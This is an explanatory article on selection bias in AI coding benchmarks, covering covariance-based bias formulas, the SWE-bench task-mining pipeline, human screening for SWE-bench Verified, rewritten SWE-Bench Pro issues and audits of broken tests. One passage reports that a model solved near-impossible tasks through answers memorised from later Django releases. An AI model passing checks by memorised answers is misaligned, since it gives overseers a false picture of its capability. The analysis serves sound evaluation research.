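# Selection bias in AI benchmarks whose makers also choose the tasks

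## How a benchmark score depends on which tasks were chosen

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run an AI system on the tasks and use the share it gets right to compare systems or to support a claim about what a system can do. That claim nearly always covers more than the tasks in the benchmark. Someone who reports that a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs code by itself) solves 70% of a benchmark wants to say something about how well it programs in general.

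*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the known answer. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) caution that there is no general way to prove that a concrete benchmark faithfully measures an abstract skill. A narrower and easier question is how the score would have changed if the builders had picked other tasks.

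### Who supplies the parts

Coding benchmarks are a good example because much of their raw material is public. The code-hosting site GitHub describes a repository in its glossary as something like a project's folder, containing all the project's files and each file's revision history. An issue is a suggested improvement, a task or a question about the repository, and anyone can open one on a public repository. A pull request is a proposed change, which the repository's collaborators either reject or accept by merging it into their own version of the code.

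An issue and the pull request that resolved it already contain most of a benchmark task. The AI system receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Evaluators run hidden tests, which the system could not see while it worked, and count the task as solved if they pass. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks made this way from 12 Python repositories. These are *mined tasks*, whereas an *authored task* is one that somebody wrote for the benchmark. Both kinds need a *reference solution*, which is the known correct answer (for a mined task, the change that the maintainers merged), and a *grader*, which is the tests or rubric used to decide whether an answer counts as correct.

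Making and running a benchmark involves five roles: choosing the source of the tasks, writing them, filtering out unsuitable ones, grading the answers and running the models. With tasks mined from code repositories, people outside the benchmark team did much of the writing and grading before the benchmark existed. For example, a user reported a bug because it was in the way, and a contributor added tests because the project expected them. Neither had any view on which AI model would do well. In *arm's-length selection*, the tasks are also chosen without knowledge of the results or a stake in them, whether by people or by rules. Mining only partly achieves this, because the benchmark team still picks the repositories and the filters.

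When one team holds several of the roles, what it learns in one can influence its work in another. Engineers who saw a model do badly on database code last month remember it when they pick this month's tasks. They may also use a *model-based filter*, which keeps or drops a task according to whether certain models solve it. If one person writes the task, the reference solution and the grader, a misreading of the problem can go into all three with nobody else to catch it. A stake in the outcome can add further bias. Methodologists value the *neutral comparison*, a study whose authors have no method of their own among those compared, but neutral authors can still remember which tasks their favourite models did badly on.

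### Population, frame and two kinds of error

Survey statisticians have long studied this problem, and their terms apply here. The *target population* is every task to which a claim based on the benchmark applies. The *sampling frame* is the list or source from which the builders could have drawn tasks. If the claim is "this agent can fix most software bugs", the target population includes bugs in the private code of banks and hospitals, while the frame may contain only bugs from popular public projects. Survey agencies face the same gap. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* mentions the high cost of collecting data in remote areas as one reason for leaving out people whom a survey is about. When builders write the tasks themselves, the frame is even less clearly defined, because it consists of whatever tasks they could think of.

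*Selection bias* is a systematic gap between results on the chosen tasks and results on the target population, caused by how the builders chose the tasks. *Sampling error* is chance variation from using a limited number of tasks. For a score of 70% on a random sample of 500 tasks, the usual 95% margin is about 4 points either way; with 50,000 tasks, it is about 0.4. Adding tasks reduces sampling error but does not necessarily reduce selection bias.

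The error bars on a published score cover sampling error at most. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for chance in which questions were included, and two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. But the usual calculation treats the questions as a random draw from that universe. If the benchmark's makers favoured one kind of question, the interval will be centred in the wrong place, and its width will not show this.

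Selection bias is different from contamination and faulty grading, which are often discussed alongside it. Contamination means that a model has already seen the tasks or their answers, usually in its training data, so it succeeds where it would fail on an equivalent new task. Faulty grading means that the grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. Both make the result on an included task misleading, whereas selection bias concerns which tasks are included. A team could write new, secret tasks and grade them perfectly but still have a lopsided set, or draw tasks at random from a perfect list and find that models had memorised half the answers. Bean and colleagues make a separate recommendation about contamination, and Bowman and Dahl treat correct labels and coverage as separate requirements.

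### How large the bias in a score is

Take every task in the target population. Let $Y$ be 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it does not, and let $R$ be 1 if the task is in the benchmark and 0 if it is not. Write $E$ for an average over the whole population. The true score is then $E[Y]$. The benchmark score is the number of kept tasks that the model solves, divided by the number of kept tasks, which is $E[RY]/E[R]$. Subtracting one from the other gives

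$$\frac{E[RY]}{E[R]} - E[Y] \;=\; \frac{E[RY]-E[R]\,E[Y]}{E[R]} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{E[R]}.$$

The covariance in the numerator measures whether solved tasks were more likely than unsolved ones to be included in the benchmark. If they were, the benchmark score is too high; if they were less likely to be included, it is too low. Meng (2018) builds a general theory of data quality on this identity in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any way of choosing tasks, random or not, provided that the recorded values can be trusted, which they may not be if there is contamination or faulty grading.

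Suppose there are 10,000 tasks, half easy and half hard, and a model solves 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its true score is 60%. If each easy task has a 0.3 probability of being included in the benchmark and each hard task 0.1, the benchmark will contain about 1,500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. The model will solve about 1,200 of the easy tasks and 200 of the hard ones, or 1,400 out of 2,000, so its benchmark score will be about 70%, 10 points above its true score. The formula gives the same difference. $E[R]$ is 0.2 and $E[RY]$ is 0.14, so the covariance is 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.02, and 0.02/0.2 is 0.1, or 10 points.

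Adding more tasks does not remove this bias. If the universe were a hundred times larger, with a million tasks, the benchmark would grow to 200,000 tasks and the model would solve 140,000 of them, which is still 70%. Doubling both selection probabilities, to 0.6 and 0.2, would also leave the 10-point bias unchanged, because easy tasks would still be three times as likely to be included. Only the margin of error shrinks, from about 2 points at 2,000 tasks to 0.2 at 200,000. The larger benchmark therefore makes the wrong score look much more precise, an effect that Meng calls the "Big Data Paradox".

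A very small correlation between a task being kept and being solved can produce such a gap. In the example, the correlation is about 0.10. If the benchmark kept only one task in a thousand, with the same three-to-one preference, the correlation would be about 0.006, but the bias would still be 10 points. Meng found a correlation of similar size in survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people estimate Trump's share no more accurately than a random sample of about 400 would.

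Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with AI evaluation data. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every response from a language model, so the true averages were known. They sampled responses that the user had rejected at about twice the rate of the others, then computed averages as though the sampling had been random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. They also point out that the labelled sample alone cannot confirm any assumption about how the selection worked, which complicates repairing a benchmark afterwards. In the made-up case, someone who has only the 2,000 kept tasks sees a score of 70% and cannot tell that hard tasks are missing.

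Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) objected to judging data this way in *Big data, big problems*, where they defended a large COVID-19 survey against a critique that used Meng's framework. They argued that the framework serves only one goal, estimating a population average, and leaves no room for measurement error. The first objection matters for benchmarks because many people who read a leaderboard want to know which model is better and don't care whether the true score is 60% or 70%. If the choice of tasks raised every model's score by the same 10 points, the ranking would not change.

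### When the question is which model is better

Whether the order does survive depends on the tasks that were left out. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, splits the population into kept and excluded tasks. Let $W$ be the excluded share, and let $\Delta$ be the score of model A minus the score of model B. For any score that is an average over tasks, such as the percentage solved,

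$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = (1-W)\,\Delta_{\text{kept}} + W\,\Delta_{\text{excluded}}.$$

The benchmark measures only $\Delta_{\text{kept}}$. Rearranging the equation shows that the lead on the target equals the lead on the benchmark minus $W$ times the amount by which the lead is smaller on the excluded tasks. The lead disappears when that difference reaches $|\Delta_{\text{kept}}|/W$, and the order reverses when the difference is larger. For a 5-point lead with 80% of the tasks excluded, the break-even difference is 5/0.8 = 6.25 points. Model A therefore loses its lead on the target if it trails by only 1.25 points on the excluded tasks, and falls behind if it trails by more.

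The same made-up population produces this result if we add a model B that solves 70% of the easy tasks, slightly fewer than A, and 50% of the hard ones, slightly more than A.

| Tasks | Easy | Hard | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1,500 | 500 | 70% | 65% | +5 |
| Excluded | 3,500 | 4,500 | 57.5% | 58.75% | −1.25 |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Models A and B are equally good, but A scores 5 points higher on the benchmark because the preference for easy tasks inflated A's score by 10 points and B's by only 5. Selection bias doesn't change a ranking when it affects all the models' scores equally, but there is no particular reason to expect this when the models have different strengths.

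The break-even depends heavily on $W$. If a tenth of the tasks are excluded, a 5-point lead would have to be 50 points smaller on those tasks to disappear overall. As $W$ approaches 1, the break-even approaches the lead itself, and a model that is even slightly behind on the excluded tasks is behind overall. Li audited ten widely reused benchmarks, in fields such as product recommendation and document search, and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated. A benchmark of a few hundred coding tasks leaves out nearly all of software engineering, so its $W$ is practically 1.

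A benchmark score alone doesn't establish which model is better on the full population of tasks, but this doesn't mean that rankings are usually wrong. Without further assumptions, a 5-point lead at $W = 0.8$ is compatible with anything from a 79-point deficit to an 81-point lead on the full population, an implausibly wide range for two similar models. In practice, a model that is better on the kept tasks is often better on the rest too, but this is an assumption about the excluded tasks, and testing it requires results on at least some of them. Li obtained such results for one benchmark and found one reversal among 15 pairs of models.

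### Cherry-picking and unnoticed preference

In deliberate cherry-picking, a team runs its models on a pool of candidate tasks and keeps the ones that produce the score it wants. This surely happens, but it is probably the less interesting case, because the same covariance between selection and score can arise without anyone intending it.

A conscientious engineer can bias a benchmark score without looking at any model's results. She might drop one candidate task because its description is vague, another because the software won't install, and a third because its tests take an hour to run. Each decision is defensible. But if vague descriptions and awkward software also make tasks harder for AI models, she will drop hard tasks more often than easy ones, and the keeping rates could end up near the 0.3 and 0.1 in the example. A colleague who finds easy tasks dull and keeps whatever looks interesting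 would push the score the other way. The formula has terms for $R$ and $Y$ but none for motive, so good faith doesn't reduce the bias, and finding such a bias is not evidence that anyone cheated.

Bowman and Dahl make a similar point about test items that experts write. Researchers who write the items have fine-grained control over the data that their field will use to evaluate its own systems, and they can "intentionally or unintentionally" tilt that data toward phenomena that are already well studied. Bowman and Dahl consider this useful in a diagnostic test for one known weakness but counterproductive in a benchmark that should cover a whole skill. They think naturally occurring material is only a partial solution, because for many language tasks no natural source isolates the ability being tested, and the questions people ask an existing product reflect what they believe it can do.

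### How benchmark makers pick tasks in practice

Choosing tasks at random would remove the preference, because a task's chance of selection could not then depend on whether models solve it, but few benchmark makers rely on this method. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. They define random sampling as setting out a space of possible tasks and selecting from it at random. They found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling, and 7.0% used no other method.

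Convenience sampling, which takes items from readily available datasets, was the only method used in 12.3% of the benchmarks reviewed. In the review's results, another 27.0% used it in part, but in its recommendations 27.0% is the total. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators, whose questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions has the same limitation, so a model's score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

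Most builders used their judgement to choose tasks. In 55.2% of the benchmarks, they picked items strategically to cover a space they had defined, and in 46.2% they selected items from a larger set using stated criteria. The builders of 43.3% wrote at least some new items by hand. These categories overlap because many teams combined methods. Even the builders of the 7.0% that used only random sampling had set the boundaries of the task space they sampled from. The figures are approximate because one main reviewer coded each article, and agreement on the 46 articles that two people coded was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

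## Taking tasks from real issues

Early coding benchmarks consisted mostly of short, self-contained exercises that researchers wrote themselves. Jimenez and colleagues wanted problems from working software, so they built SWE-bench using a pipeline that turns a GitHub project's history into benchmark tasks. Many later coding benchmarks follow the same steps, so SWE-bench is a good example of which decisions a benchmark team can leave to other people.

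### From pull requests to tasks

The team first chose projects by popularity, taking the 100 most downloaded packages in August 2023 from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. They then found each package's GitHub repository and checked that its licence allowed free use. The finished benchmark covers only 12 projects, and this narrow selection has effects of its own. The 12 include Django, a framework for building websites, and scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and together they had 93,139 pull requests.

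A script then kept only merged pull requests whose title, description or commit messages referred to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24". The pull request also had to edit at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, which suggested that the contributor had added a test for the fix. This left 11,407 candidates.

In each candidate pull request, the changes to test files became the hidden tests, the remaining changes became the reference solution, and the code from just before the pull request became the starting point. The task description consisted of the issue's text and any comments posted before the first commit of the fix, since later comments might give the solution away.

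In the last step, the team worked out by hand how to install each release of each project, then ran the tests on the old code and again with the reference solution in place. They kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second (a "fail-to-pass" test). They discarded tasks where anything failed to install or run, which generally removed about half of the candidates, and tasks where the first run produced a missing-name error. Such an error often meant that the tests called a function introduced by the reference solution, and nobody could guess its name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the original pull requests.

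One of these tasks comes from Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model that Jimenez and colleagues tested found the right function, but wrote its fix as though the setting were always on. The fix failed a test that checks the output with the setting off. That test came from the Sphinx project, so the benchmark team did not have to foresee the mistake.

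### What the team left to others

The benchmark team didn't write the issue, the fix or the tests, and it didn't decide when the problem came up, so it couldn't use any of these to influence the result.

Someone who works with language models every day knows which phrasings help them and which cause mistakes, and can hardly avoid using that knowledge when writing a task. The person who reported the Sphinx bug, by contrast, was writing to Sphinx's maintainers. Users report bugs when they run into them, regardless of how models scored the month before. A mined benchmark can also include issues opened after a model's training ended, without anyone having to invent new problems.

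This left the team with general rules, which it applied to every pull request in the same way. None of the rules depends on whether a model solves the task. Model results also gave the team little basis for choosing among tasks, since the best model in the main experiment, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. A second team using the same rules would end up with nearly the same benchmark. Differences could come from installation, where a more patient engineer might keep tasks that another would lose.

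The rules can still bias the score if fixes that come with a linked issue and new tests are easier or harder for models than other fixes.

### What the rules leave out

Even among the 12 projects, the rules changed the mix. Django supplied 18% of the pull requests but 37% of the tasks. About 5% of its pull requests made it into the benchmark, compared with 0.5% for Flask, a smaller web framework. The rules favoured Django unintentionally, evidently because its contributors link issues and write tests in a way that suits the pipeline.

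The effect of this on early scores was small. Jimenez and colleagues published Claude 2's results for each project, from a run in which the model received the files that needed editing. Weighting those results by each project's share of pull requests, instead of its share of tasks, lowers the average from about 5.0% to 4.5%. This corrects only the balance between projects, not the differences between the Django fixes that became tasks and those that didn't.

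*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger example that applies the method to 20 programming languages and shows where most of the losses occur. The team, from the cloud computing company Nebius, built the collection to train coding agents, but the steps are nearly the same as for a benchmark.

| Condition | Pull requests left | Kept from the step before |
|---|---|---|
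| All collected | 29,511,758 | |
| Changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Also links to an issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Project passes filters such as popularity | 583,809 | 72% |
| Installs and has a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Bias depends on whether the real programming work that was excluded differs from the work that was kept. The ratio doesn't measure that difference, because many pull requests correct a typo or update a version number, and few people would count those in the target population.

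Developers often don't write automated tests for changes to a page's appearance, a build script or a configuration file, so requiring tests removes much of that work. The pipeline also handles only software that runs in a single container (a package with everything a program needs). This excludes systems that depend on several services or an external database, as much commercial software does. Badertdinov and colleagues list the single-container restriction among their limitations.

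The installation step is odder because an AI agent performed it. The agent had one attempt per project, and only 4,006 of the 21,692 projects produced a usable task. In a separate trial on 103 tasks, the best setup succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten, so the agent probably missed many usable projects by trying only once. Projects that one language model installs easily may also be ones where other language models fix bugs easily. If so, the step would raise scores, but Badertdinov and colleagues did not test this.

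They tried to get around the requirement for a linked issue, which excludes more than nine-tenths of the pull requests that have tests. For over 120,000 additional tasks, they had a language model write a problem description from the pull request and its code. They then compared 509 of these descriptions with human-written ones. An AI judge found that 23% revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution. A user who reports a bug usually can't leak the fix because they don't know it. Dropping the requirement brings in more kinds of work, but the descriptions are then written from code that includes the fix.

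### Fixes with a linked issue are not typical fixes

Software researchers faced the problem of missing links between bugs and their fixes long before coding agents existed. To predict where bugs would appear, they needed to know which code changes had fixed which bugs, but developers only sometimes mentioned the bug's number in the message accompanying the change. Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) asked in *Fair and Balanced?* whether the fixes with a recorded link resembled the rest.

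They could answer part of the question because a project's bug database lists all its fixed bugs, with or without a link to the code. They compared the linked bugs with the full list in several open-source projects, including the Apache web server, the Eclipse programming environment and the Gnome desktop. The share of fixed bugs with a link ranged from 8% in OpenOffice to 55% in Netbeans.

Bird and colleagues found that serious bugs were less likely to have links, although they had expected the opposite because developers would handle such bugs with more care. In Apache, 63% of the fixed minor bugs had a link, compared with 15% of the "blockers", which stop a function from working and have no workaround. The researchers found the same trend in Eclipse and Gnome when they used their own, more thorough way of finding links. It was absent in AspectJ, a smaller project with 343 linked bugs,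 and in an older Eclipse dataset. The people who fixed linked bugs were also more experienced. In Eclipse, the person who closed a linked bug had typically closed 457 others before it, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs.

The paper compares this to a telephone poll before the 1948 US presidential election. The pollsters picked telephone owners at random, but telephone owners were mostly wealthy and wealth correlated with political affiliation, so choosing at random didn't correct the skew in the sampling frame.

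A pipeline that searches for "fixes #24" also relies on developers to link their fixes to issues. The 2009 percentages probably don't carry over to GitHub, where issues and code are in one place and linking is easier. It is unclear whether the bias would raise or lower benchmark scores, since a blocker can have a one-line fix and a minor bug can take days. Bird and colleagues could compare bugs only by what the bug database recorded, such as severity. They could not compare the code changes, because without a link it is hard to tell which changes were bug fixes. Builders of a mined benchmark have the same problem and know very little about the fixes they missed.

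### Human screening brings judgement back

A more immediate problem is that some inherited tasks are also unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a scikit-learn task based on an issue about a function that ignores one of its settings. The project's developers decided to retire the setting and show a warning to anyone who used it. The hidden test checks for the exact text of that warning, which the developers chose while discussing the pull request. An AI system sees only the issue, so it has almost no chance of passing.

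OpenAI, which was using SWE-bench to track what its models could do, hired 93 software developers to review a random sample of 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. The reviewers marked 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% as having unfair tests. With other problems included, OpenAI excluded 68.3%. From the remaining tasks, about 540, it chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and picking the rest at random.

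GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one with the same supporting software. If about 32% of the tasks passed the review and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, it must have solved around 8% of the excluded tasks to reach 16% overall. So at least some of the excluded tasks were solvable. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was "likely to be overzealous" but preferred to be confident in the remaining tasks.

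The screening also made the benchmark easier. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the sampled tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with only 9% of the tasks in Verified (45 of 500). About 12% of the long tasks ended up in the benchmark, compared with 34% of the shorter ones, even though OpenAI gave the long ones priority. The people choosing the tasks were trying to be fair, but shorter tasks were still nearly three times as likely to be included, a ratio close to the one in the previous section's made-up example.

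OpenAI argued that the rise in scores was mostly a correction. Models did better on Verified even among tasks of equal estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest bands. One would expect this if the review had removed impossible tasks, but not if it had only increased the share of easy ones. The argument is good, but it doesn't rule out that both things happened, and OpenAI allowed that the shift towards easier tasks might explain part of the increase. Vague issues are a defect in a benchmark if its score is meant to show that a model can fix clearly described bugs. But if the score is meant to show that a model can deal with the issues users actually write, vague issues belong to the target population and removing them introduces selection bias.

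### Rewriting the issues

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) also takes its tasks from changes that real developers made. The team works at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, and wanted harder tasks that models were less likely to have seen in training. They excluded changes of ten lines or fewer and allowed no project more than 100 tasks. They collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and published 731 of them, from 11 projects.

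But staff rewrote the users' description of each problem in the style of an issue and added a list of requirements based on the reference solution and the tests. Where necessary, they named the functions that the tests would call. They also dropped tests that seemed irrelevant or too broad.

In a trial with a limited budget, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full description and 8.4% without the added requirements and function names. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to narrow tests, which reject valid solutions that use other names. That is surely a large part of it, but a list of requirements also leaves the model less to work out, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Either way, about two thirds of GPT-5's score depended on text that the benchmark team had written, even though the fixes themselves came from independent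 projects.

### Two audits by OpenAI

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

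The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one particular implementation. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a solution that does the same job under another name fails. The task had passed both human review and SWE-bench's filter for missing-name errors, which was meant to catch such tasks.

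In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests covered things that the description didn't mention. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues. The task description came from only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so models often made the described fix and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are naturally more common. OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks, so the flawed tasks it found number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Looking at failures is also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, since those produce undeserved passes. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, cite SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to Verified. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions from leading systems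 that the original tests had accepted.

Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks in Verified. They gave two AI models from different companies each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged the 117 tasks (23%) for which both answers were no. The 30 best systems on the leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

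That gap could simply mean that the flagged tasks are harder. To check, the researchers had an AI model loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61% passed. When the model was made to loosen tests even though neither model had objected to the task, only 29% passed, so the method seems to separate unfair tests from hard tasks reasonably well. Counting the newly accepted solutions would give each of the 30 systems between 33 and 60 more solved tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 percentage points. Because the gain varies by system, their ranking could also change.

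Unfair tests that no one could pass by skill alone in effect measure memorization when a model has seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests used a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the option from Django's later releases.

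OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited Pro too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) being judged broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the two figures as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks it missed would add to these totals.

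Tests that were too strict and descriptions that left out what the tests checked appeared again. The auditors also found misleading descriptions, which point towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that check too little. The engineers and the AI-assisted review disagreed most about these weak tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the review for 4.1%. Weak tests raise scores while the other flaws mostly lower them, so the audit doesn't show how far off the published scores were, or even whether a particular system's score was too high or too low.

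### Repairing the tasks or writing new ones

OpenAI attributed the many flaws that survived human review to the source of the tasks. Issues and pull requests are part of an often long conversation between people working on the same software, and the final code reflects decisions that aren't in the original issue. Contributors write tests to confirm that their own change works. They have no reason to make those tests accept every other correct solution, because nobody else is going to submit one. The tests are independent of the evaluator because contributors write them for their own purposes, but for the same reason they can be unreliable for grading other solutions.

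Scale AI responded by repairing the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work. When a task description left out something the tests checked, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new description alone. When the tests were at fault, the engineers generally discarded the task. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, which is 66% in total. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only technical grading files. Unstated requirements accounted for 141 of the repaired or removed tasks.

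The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version. Fairer grading must explain some of that, but the tasks have also changed. Once the description states an exact error message or the order of a list, the model no longer has to work out what the maintainers would want. Each such repair makes the grade more reliable but also makes the task a little less like the issue that a user wrote.

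In July, OpenAI instead retracted its five-month-old recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for "new benchmarks built by experienced software developers specifically to test model capabilities". OpenAI has a stake in the matter, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported the audit together with the release of the company's latest model. But the repairs by Scale AI's own engineers confirm that the flaws are real. Developers who write a task from scratch can describe it fully and design tests that accept any correct solution. However, they would also choose the problem, its wording and what counts as solving it, knowing that they were testing an AI model.

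## Choosing the repositories

In a mined benchmark, other people have written the issues, fixes and tests, but the benchmark team decides which projects to mine. It usually has more freedom in this choice than at any later step. The team selects pull requests by applying rules to thousands of items that none of its members has read, whereas a list of a dozen projects is short enough for everyone to have an opinion about each one. The engineers who draw up the list have probably used many of the candidates, and may know from earlier work which ones models can handle.

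Each project on a short list also has a large effect on the score. A benchmark score is the average of the model's success rates on the projects, weighted by each project's share of the tasks. If a project supplies 10% of the tasks and the team replaces it with one where the model's success rate is 30 points lower, the score falls by 3 points. Django supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), so replacing it with a project where the model does 30 points worse would lower the score by almost 14 points.

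### A short list or a rule

A team can set conditions and consider every project that meets them, instead of picking projects itself. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, did this for SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark they planned to update every month. They began with the 8,577 Python projects on GitHub that had over 1,000 stars in April 2025 (a star is a user's bookmark, and a common measure of popularity). They then required more than 200 issues and pull requests, over 200 forks (copies made by other users) and at least 60% of the code in Python, which left 3,316 projects. Requiring a valid open-source licence left 2,609.

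The first release has 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, or 3.6% of those that qualified. The rest dropped out either when the team searched for issues created since January 2024 that had a linked fix and new tests, or when an AI agent tried to install the software.

Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench++*, set a lower popularity threshold of more than 100 stars. They also required recent activity, a recognisable testing framework and more than 10,000 lines of code. Their search covered 11 programming languages and found 137,048 suitable pull requests. They turned 11,133 of these, from 3,971 projects, into tasks.

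Choosing repositories by a rule, such as a minimum of 1,000 stars, also involves judgement, because someone has to set the threshold. But anyone can see the threshold and try another, and the team can't drop a single awkward project without changing the rule for all of them. A hand-picked list usually comes with no record of the projects the team considered and rejected.

### What the conditions select for

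Popularity thresholds exclude most of the projects where people use coding agents. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) analyses 116,211 projects in which agents have opened pull requests. Of these, 2,807 (2.4%) have more than 100 stars. Many of the others are presumably personal experiments that few people would count in the target population, but some are likely to be small companies' working code.

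Commercial repositories often don't resemble popular open-source projects. In *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of 4,225 industrial repositories, the median repository has about 14,000 lines of code, 46 recorded changes and one pull request. It would meet the size condition for SWE-Bench++, but with only one pull request it would have almost nothing to mine for tasks.

Models have also learned more about popular code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what their code did. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and of the four changes, renaming caused the largest drop. The disguise didn't lower scores on issues created after the models' release,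 so it probably doesn't make the tasks themselves harder. The models may have memorised the particular issues, which is contamination, or they may have learned a lot about famous projects in general. That general learning would also help them on any other benchmark that uses the same projects, however new its issues.

*Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) shows most clearly how licences, testing habits and installation affect the choice of repositories. It introduces two Python benchmarks and reports how many projects were left after each selection step. SWEE-Bench started from the 8,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, and SWA-Bench from lists made up mainly of popular applications.

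| Condition | SWEE-Bench projects | SWA-Bench projects |
|---|---|---|
| On the starting list | 8,000 | 475 |
| Repository found on GitHub | 7,057 | 440 |
| Left after preprocessing | 5,097 | 427 |
| Permissive licence | 3,800 | 227 |
| Has a merged fix with a linked issue and changed tests | 2,377 | 154 |
| Installs automatically | 514 | 44 |
| Supplies at least one task | 366 | 44 |

The licence condition removed a quarter of the remaining projects from the first list and nearly half from the second. It requires a permissive licence, which lets others reuse code with few obligations. SWE-bench-Live has a looser condition and includes projects under more restrictive open-source licences such as the GPL. Another third or so of the projects dropped out because none of their fixes had both a linked issue and changed tests. Benchmarks of this kind therefore exclude projects whose developers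 test by hand or discuss bugs in a chat room, however good the software is.

Of all the steps, installation removed the largest share of the projects that reached it, 78% on the first list and 71% on the second. SetUpAgent, which handled this step, uses a language model to extract the commands for installing and testing a project from its instructions. It runs them in a clean container and, when something fails, uses the model to diagnose the error and revise the commands, for up to four rounds. It installs only package versions that existed when the issue appeared, because later ones may not work with the old code. It accepts an installation if at least 95% of the tests pass.

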